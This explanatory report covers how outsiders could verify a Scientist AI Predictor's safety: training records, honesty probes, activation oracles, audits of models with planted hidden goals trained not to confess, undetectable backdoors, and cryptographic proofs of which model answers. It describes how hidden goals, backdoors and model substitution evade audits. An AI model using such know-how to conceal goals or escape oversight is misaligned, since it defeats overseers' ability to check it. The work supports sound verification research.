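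One reason for doubt is that neural networks tend to learn patterns that apply to many questions. Of two Predictors with the same loss, training may well be more likely to produce the one with a single broad bias than the one with thousands of unrelated errors, even if training never rewards harm.

This premise can at least be tested. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors within the same loss band to see whether quantities that influence training can predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. These quantities include gradients and the state of the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights). If they predict membership well, that would suggest C_bad is large. To repeat the test, an outsider would need saved versions and detailed logs from many training runs.

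They offer a weaker result for readers who reject the premise altogether. If the Predictor converges on P_n, and P_n is safe behind the guardrail, the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training. This does not guarantee safety at the point where a developer stops training.

### The target and the guardrail

Even a Predictor that matched P_n exactly would be safe only if P_n were a safe target. The proof by Bengio and colleagues therefore requires that nobody has built the prior or the dataset to steer the system towards harm. They think such steering would be hard to arrange and very unlikely to happen by accident. Contextualization should weaken the effect of planted falsehoods, but Bengio and colleagues don't rule out attacks on the contextualization process, which could make it record a falsehood as a fact. An outsider would have to inspect how the developer collected and sorted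 the data, and find a usable description of the prior, which in practice may exist only as choices scattered through the training code.

The guardrail also has to be adequate over a whole deployment. It evaluates answers one at a time, and many small increases in risk can add up. If its threshold α is 0.1 and each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, the guardrail would release every answer. If the effects simply added, 100 answers would raise the log-odds by 5, enough to turn a 1% risk into a 60% risk. Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody must check or assume adequacy for each harm and each deployment. They suggest a risk budget that the system uses up as it releases answers, but leave the details to future work.

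If the guardrail were inadequate even with a perfect Predictor, better training would not help. Predictors close to P_n would generally be dangerous too, so R_shell would be near 1 in the lowest loss bands.

The framework also treats silence as the safe choice, since it measures only the harm that answering adds. This is reasonable for a question about toxins. But in a hospital that relies on the system to flag drug interactions, "noprediction" could itself lead to a patient's death, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

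### Trying to refute the bound

Bengio and colleagues describe experiments that could test their claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would draw many random initializations, carry out many independent training runs, and record each Predictor's loss. They would then search for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where trained Predictors cluster. Bengio and colleagues say that such probes "can refute" the claim, which would happen if many dangerous Predictors turned up in one band, but can't certify it on their own.

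Nobody denies that dangerous Predictors exist, so the search has to establish how common they are. Suppose a red team, hired to attack the system, deliberately trained one with the same loss as an honest Predictor. This would show that the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two, but not how often an ordinary training run produces a dangerous one.

Random sampling has a different problem. R_shell describes untrained networks, which almost never have a low loss. In a simplified case, a network that guesses at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions has less than a 1 in 10^150 chance of getting 900 right. Researchers could draw initializations for centuries without reaching the bands where trained Predictors end up. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics for estimating such fractions indirectly, and a form of training with added noise that samples many networks of similar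 loss. These methods may reach some kinds of network more readily than others, so their estimates would also need checking.

It is simpler to ignore R_shell and C_bad and count how many finished runs produce a dangerous Predictor. Suppose researchers train 20 Predictors and find no dangerous one. The highest rate p that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

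Twenty clean runs are good evidence that training doesn't usually go wrong, since a process that failed half the time would produce 20 clean runs only about once in a million attempts. They are far too few to support a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, which takes about 3,000 clean runs. These figures assume that the researchers would recognize every dangerous Predictor. If they would recognize only half, the 20 runs would support a bound of about 28%.

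Few developers could afford thousands of full-sized runs. BetaKit reported that the C$300 million from Canada and Germany is meant to pay for a larger research team and computing infrastructure. Even if LawZero spent all of it on 3,000 runs, it would have only C$100,000 for each, which is very little for training a highly capable model.

Researchers will therefore have to work mainly with small Predictors, but this would let them count the dangerous ones. Deciding whether a Predictor is dangerous requires P_n's estimate of harm over a whole deployment. Nobody can calculate that for the real world, but researchers could calculate it exactly for an artificial world with a few hundred possible statements. The results would be most useful if they showed how the fraction of dangerous Predictors changed as the Predictors grew. A rise would be a serious warning, while a fall would be encouraging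 but not conclusive, because a small Predictor may be incapable of the patterns that matter in a large one.

### The records of one run

An outsider who accepted the theorem and its premises would still need to know that the developer had trained this Predictor in the required way. The table lists the main requirements and the records relevant to each. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

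| Requirement | Records that would show it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, with no pre-trained language model | Initialization code, random seed and saved starting weights | Code and starting weights |
| Fixed dataset | Dated fingerprint of the dataset, and logs of the data used at each step | Data and logs |
| Contextualized data only | Sorting rules and code, with a random sample of sources before and after rewriting | Data and code |
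| No reward from outcomes | Training objective, update rule and settings, with a list of every file and data feed that the training program read | Code and logs |
| Enough safety questions | Rule for drawing training questions, and a log of how many concerned harm | Code and logs |
| Checkpoint choice on fixed data only | Selection rule dated before the run, and the scores of every saved version | Logs and records of decisions |
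| Audited scaffold | Scaffold code, guardrail threshold, rule for choosing among self-fulfilling answers, and audit reports | Scaffold code and logs from the live server |

Nearly all of this is process access. A developer can't reliably reconstruct most of these records later, so it would have to start keeping them before the training run. The records must also be genuine, and a later section covers cryptographic ways to prove that.

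The theorem depends on random starting weights. It compares trained Predictors with the distribution of networks at the start of training, and assumes that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that had zero probability in that distribution. If every run began from the same pre-trained language model, the distribution would contain a single network, and the first training step would break the assumption. The theorem would then give no bound for a prototype built this way, even if it behaved well.

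To check the objective, a reviewer can look in the code for a loss divided into two parts, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. One part trains the Predictor's explanations of past data. The other trains the forecasts it makes from those explanations, and the code stops this second part from changing the explanations. The Predictor then can't learn a false belief about the past merely because that belief leads to convenient forecasts. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this structure satisfies the formal definition of consequence-invariance, so finding it would be good evidence that the objective meets the informal requirement but weaker evidence that it meets the formal one.

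Besides rewards for observed results, a reviewer should check for objectives that optimize for anticipated future performance, which Fornasiere and colleagues rule out. A planning program optimizes this way when it scores moves by the results it predicts for them. If a learned component chooses which databases or tools to consult, the reviewer should inspect its training in the same way. Bengio and colleagues would count a tool call as successful in that training only if the call improves the match to P_n.

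Some violations of the design would be easy to recognize, such as the final round of training on human ratings that chatbot developers commonly use. LawZero argues that training a model to please people teaches it to care about the consequences of its outputs. A verifier who found such a round in the training log would know that the developer had not followed the design, even if all the earlier training had complied with it.

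A clean log is weaker evidence, because it shows only what somebody recorded. The code under review may also differ from the code that ran. For example, an incorrect file path could feed records of last month's deployment into a dataset that everybody believed was fixed. The reviewer should therefore compare the dataset's fingerprint at the start and end of the run, and repeat a few randomly chosen training steps to see whether they produce the recorded weights.

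### Choosing between finished runs

A developer can follow every rule in the training code and still select a Predictor for its effects. Suppose it trains five Predictors on the same fixed data, deploys each to a different group of customers for six months, and keeps the one whose deployment went best. Reviewers who checked the code for all five runs would find nothing wrong, because the developer made the selection outside the code.

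Bengio and colleagues clearly intend to forbid this, since they exclude any feedback loop in which "deployment outcomes shape the selection of future Predictors". But their formal requirement covers only the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing checkpoints, and it prohibits only an "algorithmic signal". A developer could claim that a manager's choice between finished runs is not algorithmic.

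Such choices weaken the theorem by an amount an outsider can estimate. Suppose a developer trains 50 Predictors, each with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. If it picks one at random, that bound still holds. But if it uses a measure on which dangerous Predictors do well, the bound for the one it keeps rises to 5%, because the chance that at least one of the 50 is dangerous could be that high. Accuracy in deployment could be such a measure, since a dangerous Predictor could score well by making self-fulfilling forecasts.

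Selection can also build up over generations. Choosing one of five Predictors can make a trait at most five times as common. If each generation inherited the trait, perhaps through settings the developer carried over, nine rounds of selection could multiply its frequency by 5^9, or nearly two million, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million trait common. This is the worst case, and retraining from new random weights should remove many traits. But none of the nine training programs would contain a reward for outcomes.

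Banning all such selection would be unrealistic and unsafe. If a deployed Predictor contributed to a serious accident, its developer ought to withdraw it, even though withdrawal is a choice based on outcomes. But repeated withdrawals would favour versions whose harms went unnoticed. An outsider can account for this if the developer registers every run before it starts, names the release version before any trial with customers, and records the reason for each replacement. She can then compare the registered runs with the developer's computing bills to look for unregistered ones. If the developer had withdrawn two versions and kept the third, she would use a bound of 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

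## What access to the model's internals adds

With complete training records, an outsider could see how the developer trained a Predictor, but not what the network learned. To study that, she needs the weights. With them, she can watch the network compute an answer, change the computation partway through and retrain a copy. In experiments on language models with planted goals, these methods have uncovered some goals that questioning alone did not reveal, but they have failed often enough that finding no hidden goal is only limited evidence that there is none.

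### What an auditor can do with the weights

Most simply, an auditor with this access can run the Predictor without the scaffold. She would see the answers and harm estimates that the scaffold withholds, and nobody could limit or log her queries.

She can also use the weights to search for bad answers instead of sampling at random. The weights let her calculate a gradient, which shows how each small change in the input affects the answer. If a few odd wordings make the Predictor underestimate a risk, following the gradient may lead her to one quickly, while random probing could take hundreds of thousands of queries.

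Retraining a copy can reveal knowledge that the original doesn't use. Suppose the Predictor is right about the toxicity of only 60% of chemicals, and the auditor suspects it could do better. She fine-tunes a copy on 20 laboratory results and tests it on several hundred unrelated chemicals. If the copy is right about 95% of them, 20 examples can hardly have taught it that much chemistry, so the original probably had the information already. A rise to 65% would be weak evidence, because almost any extra training on a subject can help a bit.

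*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can examine and modify a model can search for failures more thoroughly, and explain them better, than auditors who can only send queries.

### An honesty probe, step by step

A probe is a small program that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. An auditor might build one to check whether the Predictor has inferred that a statement is true, regardless of the probability it reports.

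She starts with several thousand statements whose truth she knows, such as claims about the output of programs she has run. She feeds each statement to the Predictor and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, a, perhaps 4,000 long. She then fits the probe, which consists of a weight for each number, w, and a constant, b, so that w · a + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The formula 1/(1 + e^−(w · a + b)) turns this sum into a probability. She checks the probe on statements she held back, then applies it to the questions she cares about. If the probe gave a statement a probability of 0.90 and the Predictor reported 0.20, she would have a reason to investigate.

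She should include statements that the Predictor gets wrong, such as claims that a subtly flawed program works. If the Predictor answered every statement correctly, the probe might learn to read the number that the network was about to report, and its output would then always match the Predictor's.

A more basic objection is that the probe may track something that is only correlated with belief. For example, a layer might have two activations, the first high when the network has inferred that a statement is true and the second high when people often assert it. People mostly assert true things, so the true statements in the auditor's collection all have activations (1, 1) and the false ones have (−1, −1). Standard fitting methods would give both activations equal weight, and the resulting probe would classify every statement correctly. But if the auditor applied it to a popular claim that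 the network had inferred to be false, with activations (−1, 2), the sum would be +1 and the probe would wrongly classify the claim as one the network believes.

Levinstein and Herrmann pressed this objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They showed that two published kinds of probe failed to generalize in basic ways, such as from plain statements to negated ones, and they argued that collecting more true and false statements would not solve the problem. A probe that works on the whole collection might be tracking truth or some other property that matches truth on every statement in it.

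This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again, now inside the network. Access to the internals still helps somewhat, because the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies only to training that depends on a system's behaviour, not to methods that use its internals. But they also point out that an AI system may not have beliefs in a form that people can interpret, in which case no probe could find them.

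The auditor can test her probe by altering the network. She adds a multiple of w to the activations, which pushes them towards "true", and lets the network finish its computation. If the probability it gives for "this program always gives the right output" rises from 0.20 to 0.70, the network probably uses the information that the probe reads. If the probability doesn't change, the probe may have found a property that the network doesn't use. Even a large effect wouldn't show that the probe reads truth, because a Predictor that had learned to repeat popular opinion would also respond to a push towards "people assert this". To distinguish the two, she still needs claims on which popular opinion and the evidence disagree, and those are as scarce here as they are for query tests.

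### Decoding activations without knowing what to look for

An auditor has to choose a question before she can build a probe, but other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, help when she doesn't know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long catalogue. Each feature tends to be active on one recognizable topic. If a feature for government regulation were active during a question about reactor safety, the auditor would have a lead to investigate.

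Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a more direct approach and trained language models to answer ordinary questions about activations. In their main illustration, the suspect model gives hints about a secret word, "tree", which it never says. The researchers run it on a prompt and collect its activations. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, some placeholder symbols and a question about the model's goal. At each placeholder, they change the oracle's own activations, h, to

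h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where v is a list of activations from the suspect model and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. This scales v to the size of the activations that the oracle normally handles. The oracle then answers in plain language.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after a passage. For a model with 70 billion weights, training took only 90 hours on one high-end chip. The training included no activations from models with a planted secret, yet the oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. On a task about hidden instructions, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The best method that used only queries did at least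 as well on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, so access to activations did not always give an advantage.

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, a follow-up from 2026, warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. The paper treats this as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles, because a clever reader of the original prompt would give the same answers. The secret-word task largely avoids the problem, since the word never appears in the prompt. An auditor of a Predictor would need similar questions whose answers she couldn't get by reading the query herself.

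Oracles can also compare two versions of a network. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the original and the fine-tuned model's activations on the same harmless prompt. In one case its answer identified the training in risky finance, and overall it did about as well as earlier methods that used internals. An outsider who had both the Predictor from the recorded training run and the copy on the server could compare the files to see whether anyone had changed the weights, and might use an oracle to learn what the change was about.

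### Audits of models with planted goals

To learn how often such methods work, researchers need models whose goals they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The planted objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about supposed errors, such as high scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. This suggested that it had learned a general goal and not just a collection of habits.

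Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. A team that finds training documents about reward models and chocolate learns a great deal without examining any activations. The game also involved only one model. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

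*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They then trained each version not to confess. The investigator questioned a model, used any extra tool the researchers had provided, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

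With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools had another AI system write many varied prompts, such as unfinished documents for the model to complete, and did not use the model's internals. They raised the success rate to as much as 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made the investigator slightly less successful on the models with the more effective training against confession.

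One reason was that the investigator had trouble using the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the investigator missed it and kept asking general questions about puzzles. When another tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

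Results were better in other cases, such as a group of models that became sceptical about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. Conversation alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised the figure to 8 and an activation oracle raised it to 14, but two of the tools that only varied the prompts reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of what the tools find, so these figures are not an upper limit on what access to internals can add.

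Audits that rely only on queries can also fail. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that such audits missed language models with a narrow secret loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom the model served, and usually missed them even when they did.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a Predictor has a hidden goal. An audit detects such a goal with probability d and raises a false alarm about a harmless Predictor with probability f. If π is her initial probability, a clean audit changes it to

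π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

If a test detects 80% of hidden goals (d) and has a 10% false alarm rate (f), finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%. If d is 30%, the probability falls only to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.81), or about 8%. The table gives the probability of a hidden goal after each result, using the same starting probability and false alarm rate.

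| Share of hidden goals the audit detects | After a clean audit | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

An audit that detects 30% of hidden goals therefore barely changes her estimate. An audit that flags dangerous and harmless systems equally often, as in the last row, provides no evidence either way. The initial probability also matters. A critic who started at 50% would still be at 18% after a clean result from the audit that detects 80% of hidden goals.

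Several weak audits can add up, but only if they tend to miss different things. Six independent clean audits that each detect 30% of hidden goals would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 2.4%, the same as one clean audit that detects 80%. If all six used the same sparse autoencoder and missed the same goals, the last five would add almost nothing. Combining a search of the training data with probes and query tests therefore makes more sense than hiring six teams with identical tools.

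Putting the 58% from AuditBench into this formula would be a mistake, because the benchmark gives no false alarm rate. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was instructed to identify it, so the benchmark measures only how often an investigator can name a behaviour that exists. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. An investigator who makes ten guesses about every model will wrongly flag many harmless ones. If the false alarm rate were 50%, a clean result from an audit that detected 58% of hidden goals would lower the probability of a hidden goal only from 10% to 8.5%.

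Detection rates also apply only if nobody has designed the model to defeat the audit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could plant a backdoor (a secret way to change a model's answers) that no feasible set of queries would reveal. They also proved that, under further assumptions, a backdoor in some simple kinds of model could stay hidden even from someone with full access to the weights. An outsider who suspects deliberate tampering should therefore rely more on trustworthy training records than on a clean inspection of the finished network.

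### Do these rates apply to a Predictor?

Nobody has published an audit of a Predictor with a planted goal, so all the detection rates come from ordinary language models, and even those vary widely with training. In AuditBench, the average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although every group started from the same Llama model and had the same 14 behaviours. If these were true detection rates and the false alarm rate were 10%, an audit that found nothing would lower a 10% probability of a hidden goal to 5.7% in the easiest group and 8.8% in the hardest. A Predictor trained from scratch towards a different objective would differ more from both groups than they differ from each other.

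A real hidden goal might be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network. A tendency that developed over the whole training run could be spread much more widely across the network. Many of the behaviours they planted, such as flattery, also appear in ordinary conversation, while a Predictor might depart from the honest posterior only on questions about a few kinds of risk.

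The most successful tools in AuditBench would need major changes too. They work by getting a model to write revealing text, but a Predictor returns a number. Bengio and colleagues argue that people could in principle generate text with it by asking how probable each possible next word is. But that text would be a prediction of what somebody else would write. If it contained a plan to escape human control, it would show the auditor that people write such plans, not that the Predictor had one. Activation oracles would also be hard to apply. Karvonen and colleagues made each one by fine-tuning the language model whose activations it reads. A Predictor has no chatbot version to fine-tune, so somebody would have to train a separate language model to read its activations.

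Some features of the design could make the auditor's work easier. Contextualization gives her matched pairs of inputs, such as "this drug is safe" and "the manufacturer claimed that this drug is safe", and she could compare their activations across thousands of claims. If the network represented them almost identically, it would probably not have learned the distinction that the design depends on. For many questions, she can also supply the facts that determine the honest posterior, which gives her a definite standard that an auditor judging whether a chatbot flatters too much doesn't have.

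Researchers could measure detection rates directly by planting preferences in small Predictors. Suppose they trained 20 that underestimated the risks of one industry and 20 honest ones, then gave all 40 to auditors in random order. If the auditors detected 16 of the biased ones and wrongly accused 2 of the honest ones, the estimated rates would be 80% for detection and 10% for false alarms. With so few Predictors, the 95% ranges would be about 56% to 94% for detection and 1% to 32% for false alarms. Depending on the true rates, a clean audit could lower a 10% probability of bias to anything from about 0.7% to 7%. The researchers should also vary how they plant the preferences, because the AuditBench results differed so much between training methods. LawZero could run this experiment itself, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the rates if somebody else chose the preferences and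 kept the record of which Predictors were biased.

### Does the Explainer make inspection easier?

A language model's written reasoning can have little to do with how it reached its answer. The Explainer's statements are more closely connected to the result, because their probabilities determine it. An auditor who finds the 0.55 in the toxin example suspicious can examine each of the three probabilities behind it and aim her probes at the one that looks wrong.

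The Explainer also chooses which statements to consider, and this choice can affect the answer if the Predictor isn't fully coherent. Suppose the question is whether a reactor will have an accident this year. The Explainer might propose "inspectors checked the backup pump", and the Predictor might then give

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.020.

If the Explainer had proposed "the main valve is corroded" instead, the same Predictor might give

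0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037.

A coherent Predictor would reach the same total by both routes. With this Predictor, an Explainer that always mentioned the pump and never the valve would cut the estimated risk almost in half, even though nothing in the written reasoning would be false. An auditor who can run the two components separately can propose the valve herself and compare the results. She can also check many reactors for this pattern, since an Explainer that repeatedly left out statements that raised the estimate would be as suspect as a Predictor that underestimated the risk.

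The trace would contain each probability, such as the 0.01 for an accident after an inspection, but the reasons behind it would stay inside the network. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer's statements to expose a hidden agent only if the Predictor can put it into words, and they describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. The Predictor also judges those statements, so a bias in all its judgements about reactors would affect both the explanation and the answer, and the two would agree.

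When the system answers in a single pass, without the Explainer, an auditor can inspect only a number and the activations that produced it, because there is no written reasoning. She would have to rely entirely on probes and oracles to check these answers, so she would need to know which answers the system gives this way, particularly among the harm estimates that the guardrail uses.

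## Proving facts about a closed model without releasing it

An audit of a Predictor's weights applies only to the file that the auditors examined. Suppose a clean audit has lowered an outsider's probability of a hidden goal to 2.4%. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that the server runs some other version, and that a version swapped in secretly would have a hidden goal half the time. Her overall probability is then

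0.95 × 2.4% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 4.8%,

and about half of it comes from the possible swap. The developer could remove that half by proving which model answers the queries, and cryptographers can now do this for some large language models without releasing the weights. Proofs about how a developer trained a model are much less advanced.

### Committing to the weights

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. In its simplest form the code is

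c = hash(θ, r),

where θ is the file of weights, r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret, and the hash function computes a fingerprint of the two together. Nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same code, so the developer can't change the weights later and pass them off as the committed ones. The random number stops people from confirming guesses about the contents. Nobody could guess billions of weights, but somebody might well guess a short training record.

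For a large dataset, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each record separately, hashing the resulting codes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one code remains. To prove that a record belongs to a committed dataset of a billion records, the developer reveals that record and about 30 codes, one for each level of the tree.

A commitment proves little on its own, because a developer could publish one for the audited Predictor and then answer queries with a different model. Outsiders also need a way to check that the answers come from the committed model.

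### Statistical tests of identity

The easiest check is a statistical comparison that needs no cryptography, described in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). A tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, measures how much the two sets differ, and estimates how often two sets from one model would differ that much by chance. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three services that resell access to well-known models. At one of them, the test distinguished the answers sold as GPT-5's from those of the official model. According to the paper, a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

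Honest providers can fail such tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose sampling settings, hidden prompts and software, usually without documenting them. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a slight change in the randomness setting only 8% of the time. But it also flagged a change in the same model's reasoning effort 61% of the time.

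A dishonest provider can also pass by recognizing test questions and sending only those to the advertised model, or by randomly mixing that model's answers with another's (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that equality tests fail to detect substitution when it affects 20% of queries or fewer.

A Predictor would be easier to test because it returns numbers. If auditors recorded the audited copy's answers to 1,000 secret questions, outsiders could put the same questions to the server and compare the answers to several decimal places, allowing for any random choice of intermediate statements. This would almost certainly expose a different training run. It would miss a version altered only on questions about one firm's reactors if the other answers stayed the same to the published number of decimals. Identity tests were designed to catch providers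 who save money by serving a cheaper model, which changes most answers a little, but someone who wanted to influence a few decisions would change very few answers.

### Secure hardware that signs its work

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an environment that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program it loads and signs the hash with a secret key, so anyone can check remotely what is running.

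*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used enclaves to link an audit to later answers. The developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditors load an encrypted test program and its questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a record of the score and the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, which goes into a public log. When a member of the public later sends a query, a new enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. Otherwise, it returns the answer with a signed record that links the answer to the model and its score.

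Auditors test the model inside a secure enclave, without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to the developer. They could also run interpretability tools there and release only the findings.

For a Scientist AI, the signed record could also cover the scaffold. Schnabl and colleagues start each session in a fresh enclave with empty memory, which would support the claim that the Predictor remembers no earlier queries. The hash of the scaffold's code would fix the guardrail threshold and rule out hidden additions to the context. Someone would still have to read the code and confirm that it produces the published hash.

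Everyone involved must trust the hardware vendor, which in this prototype was Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware, so outsiders also need a way to reject signatures from versions known to be vulnerable. The developer could run the same audit on hardware from two vendors and let outsiders choose which signature to believe, but a break in either system could then expose the weights.

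The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, at 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The same model ran uncompressed on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU) at 202 tokens per second. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, or nearly 50 times as much. Most of the difference came from using processors without a GPU. Newer GPUs have their own secure mode, which Song reports reduces throughput on NVIDIA's H100 by 2.9% under heavy load and 15.4% with a single request at a time. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that secure mode did not extend across several GPUs, which a large Predictor would probably need.

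### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware vendor. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "the weights behind commitment c give the answer 0.05 to this query".

Such proofs are quick to check because random tests can catch errors in a long calculation. Most of a network's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, the checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

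A(Br) = Cr.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest server claims 51 in place of 50. To test the claim with r = (2, 3), the verifier multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by r gives (104, 239), so the claim fails. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this test takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If each number in r is chosen at random from two billion possibilities, a false product passes less than once in a billion tries.

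In a full proof, the developer writes the network's entire calculation as equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. The random challenges used to check the equations come from a hash of those commitments, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. Extra random numbers hide the values. The checker needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

Until recently, this took too long to be practical. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and *DiFR* (2025) reports an estimate of 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference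 prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model.

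Producing a proof still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model on the same text. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and does not hide the network's architecture. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Anthropic has proved mathematical security properties of the protocol, but the fast program that checks the proofs has passed tests and has not itself been proved correct. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* says Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its products.

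A more basic restriction is that FlashProve covers only a whole-number version of the model, while ordinary servers use rounded decimals whose last digits vary with the hardware. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every token. A provider that wants exact proofs must therefore serve that version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for models of about 30 billion weights, at 41 to 50 times the cost of running them, and reports some loss of accuracy. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

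These restrictions would matter less for a Predictor than for a chatbot. One changed token can completely change the rest of a chatbot's reply, but a Predictor returns one number, so a proof could show that the whole-number version's answer is within, say, 0.01 of the published one. LawZero also plans to train its Predictor from scratch, so it could design it for whole-number arithmetic.

The same method can prove an evaluation score. The developer proves that the model produced each answer, then proves that the answers, which stay hidden, earn a given Brier score. At FlashProve's speed, proving 530 forecasts of 1,024 tokens each would take one GPU under an hour and a half. Outsiders must choose the questions after the developer has committed to the weights. Otherwise the developer could try many tests and prove only a favorable result.

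A proof could also show that the guardrail followed its rule while keeping its harm estimates private. For the toxin question, it would establish that releasing the answer raised the log-odds of harm by more than α, without disclosing the 30% estimate. But a query answered through ten intermediate statements requires about 30 probabilities, in addition to those the guardrail needs, and the developer would have to prove every one.

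Proving a random sample of answers would take much less computation than proving every answer. The developer commits to all the answers, and outsiders then pick 1% of them at random to be proved. If the server had used another model for 1,000 of a million queries, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With only 10 such queries, the chance would be 90%.

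Sampling within a single answer is weaker. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and Song reports that it proved 5 of the network's 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. A change to one block would usually go undetected. Song's own system, which uses ordinary decimal arithmetic, by default guarantees only that less than half of the computation was wrong. That would catch a provider who runs a much cheaper model, but it would not rule out a small, deliberate change.

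### Proofs about the training run

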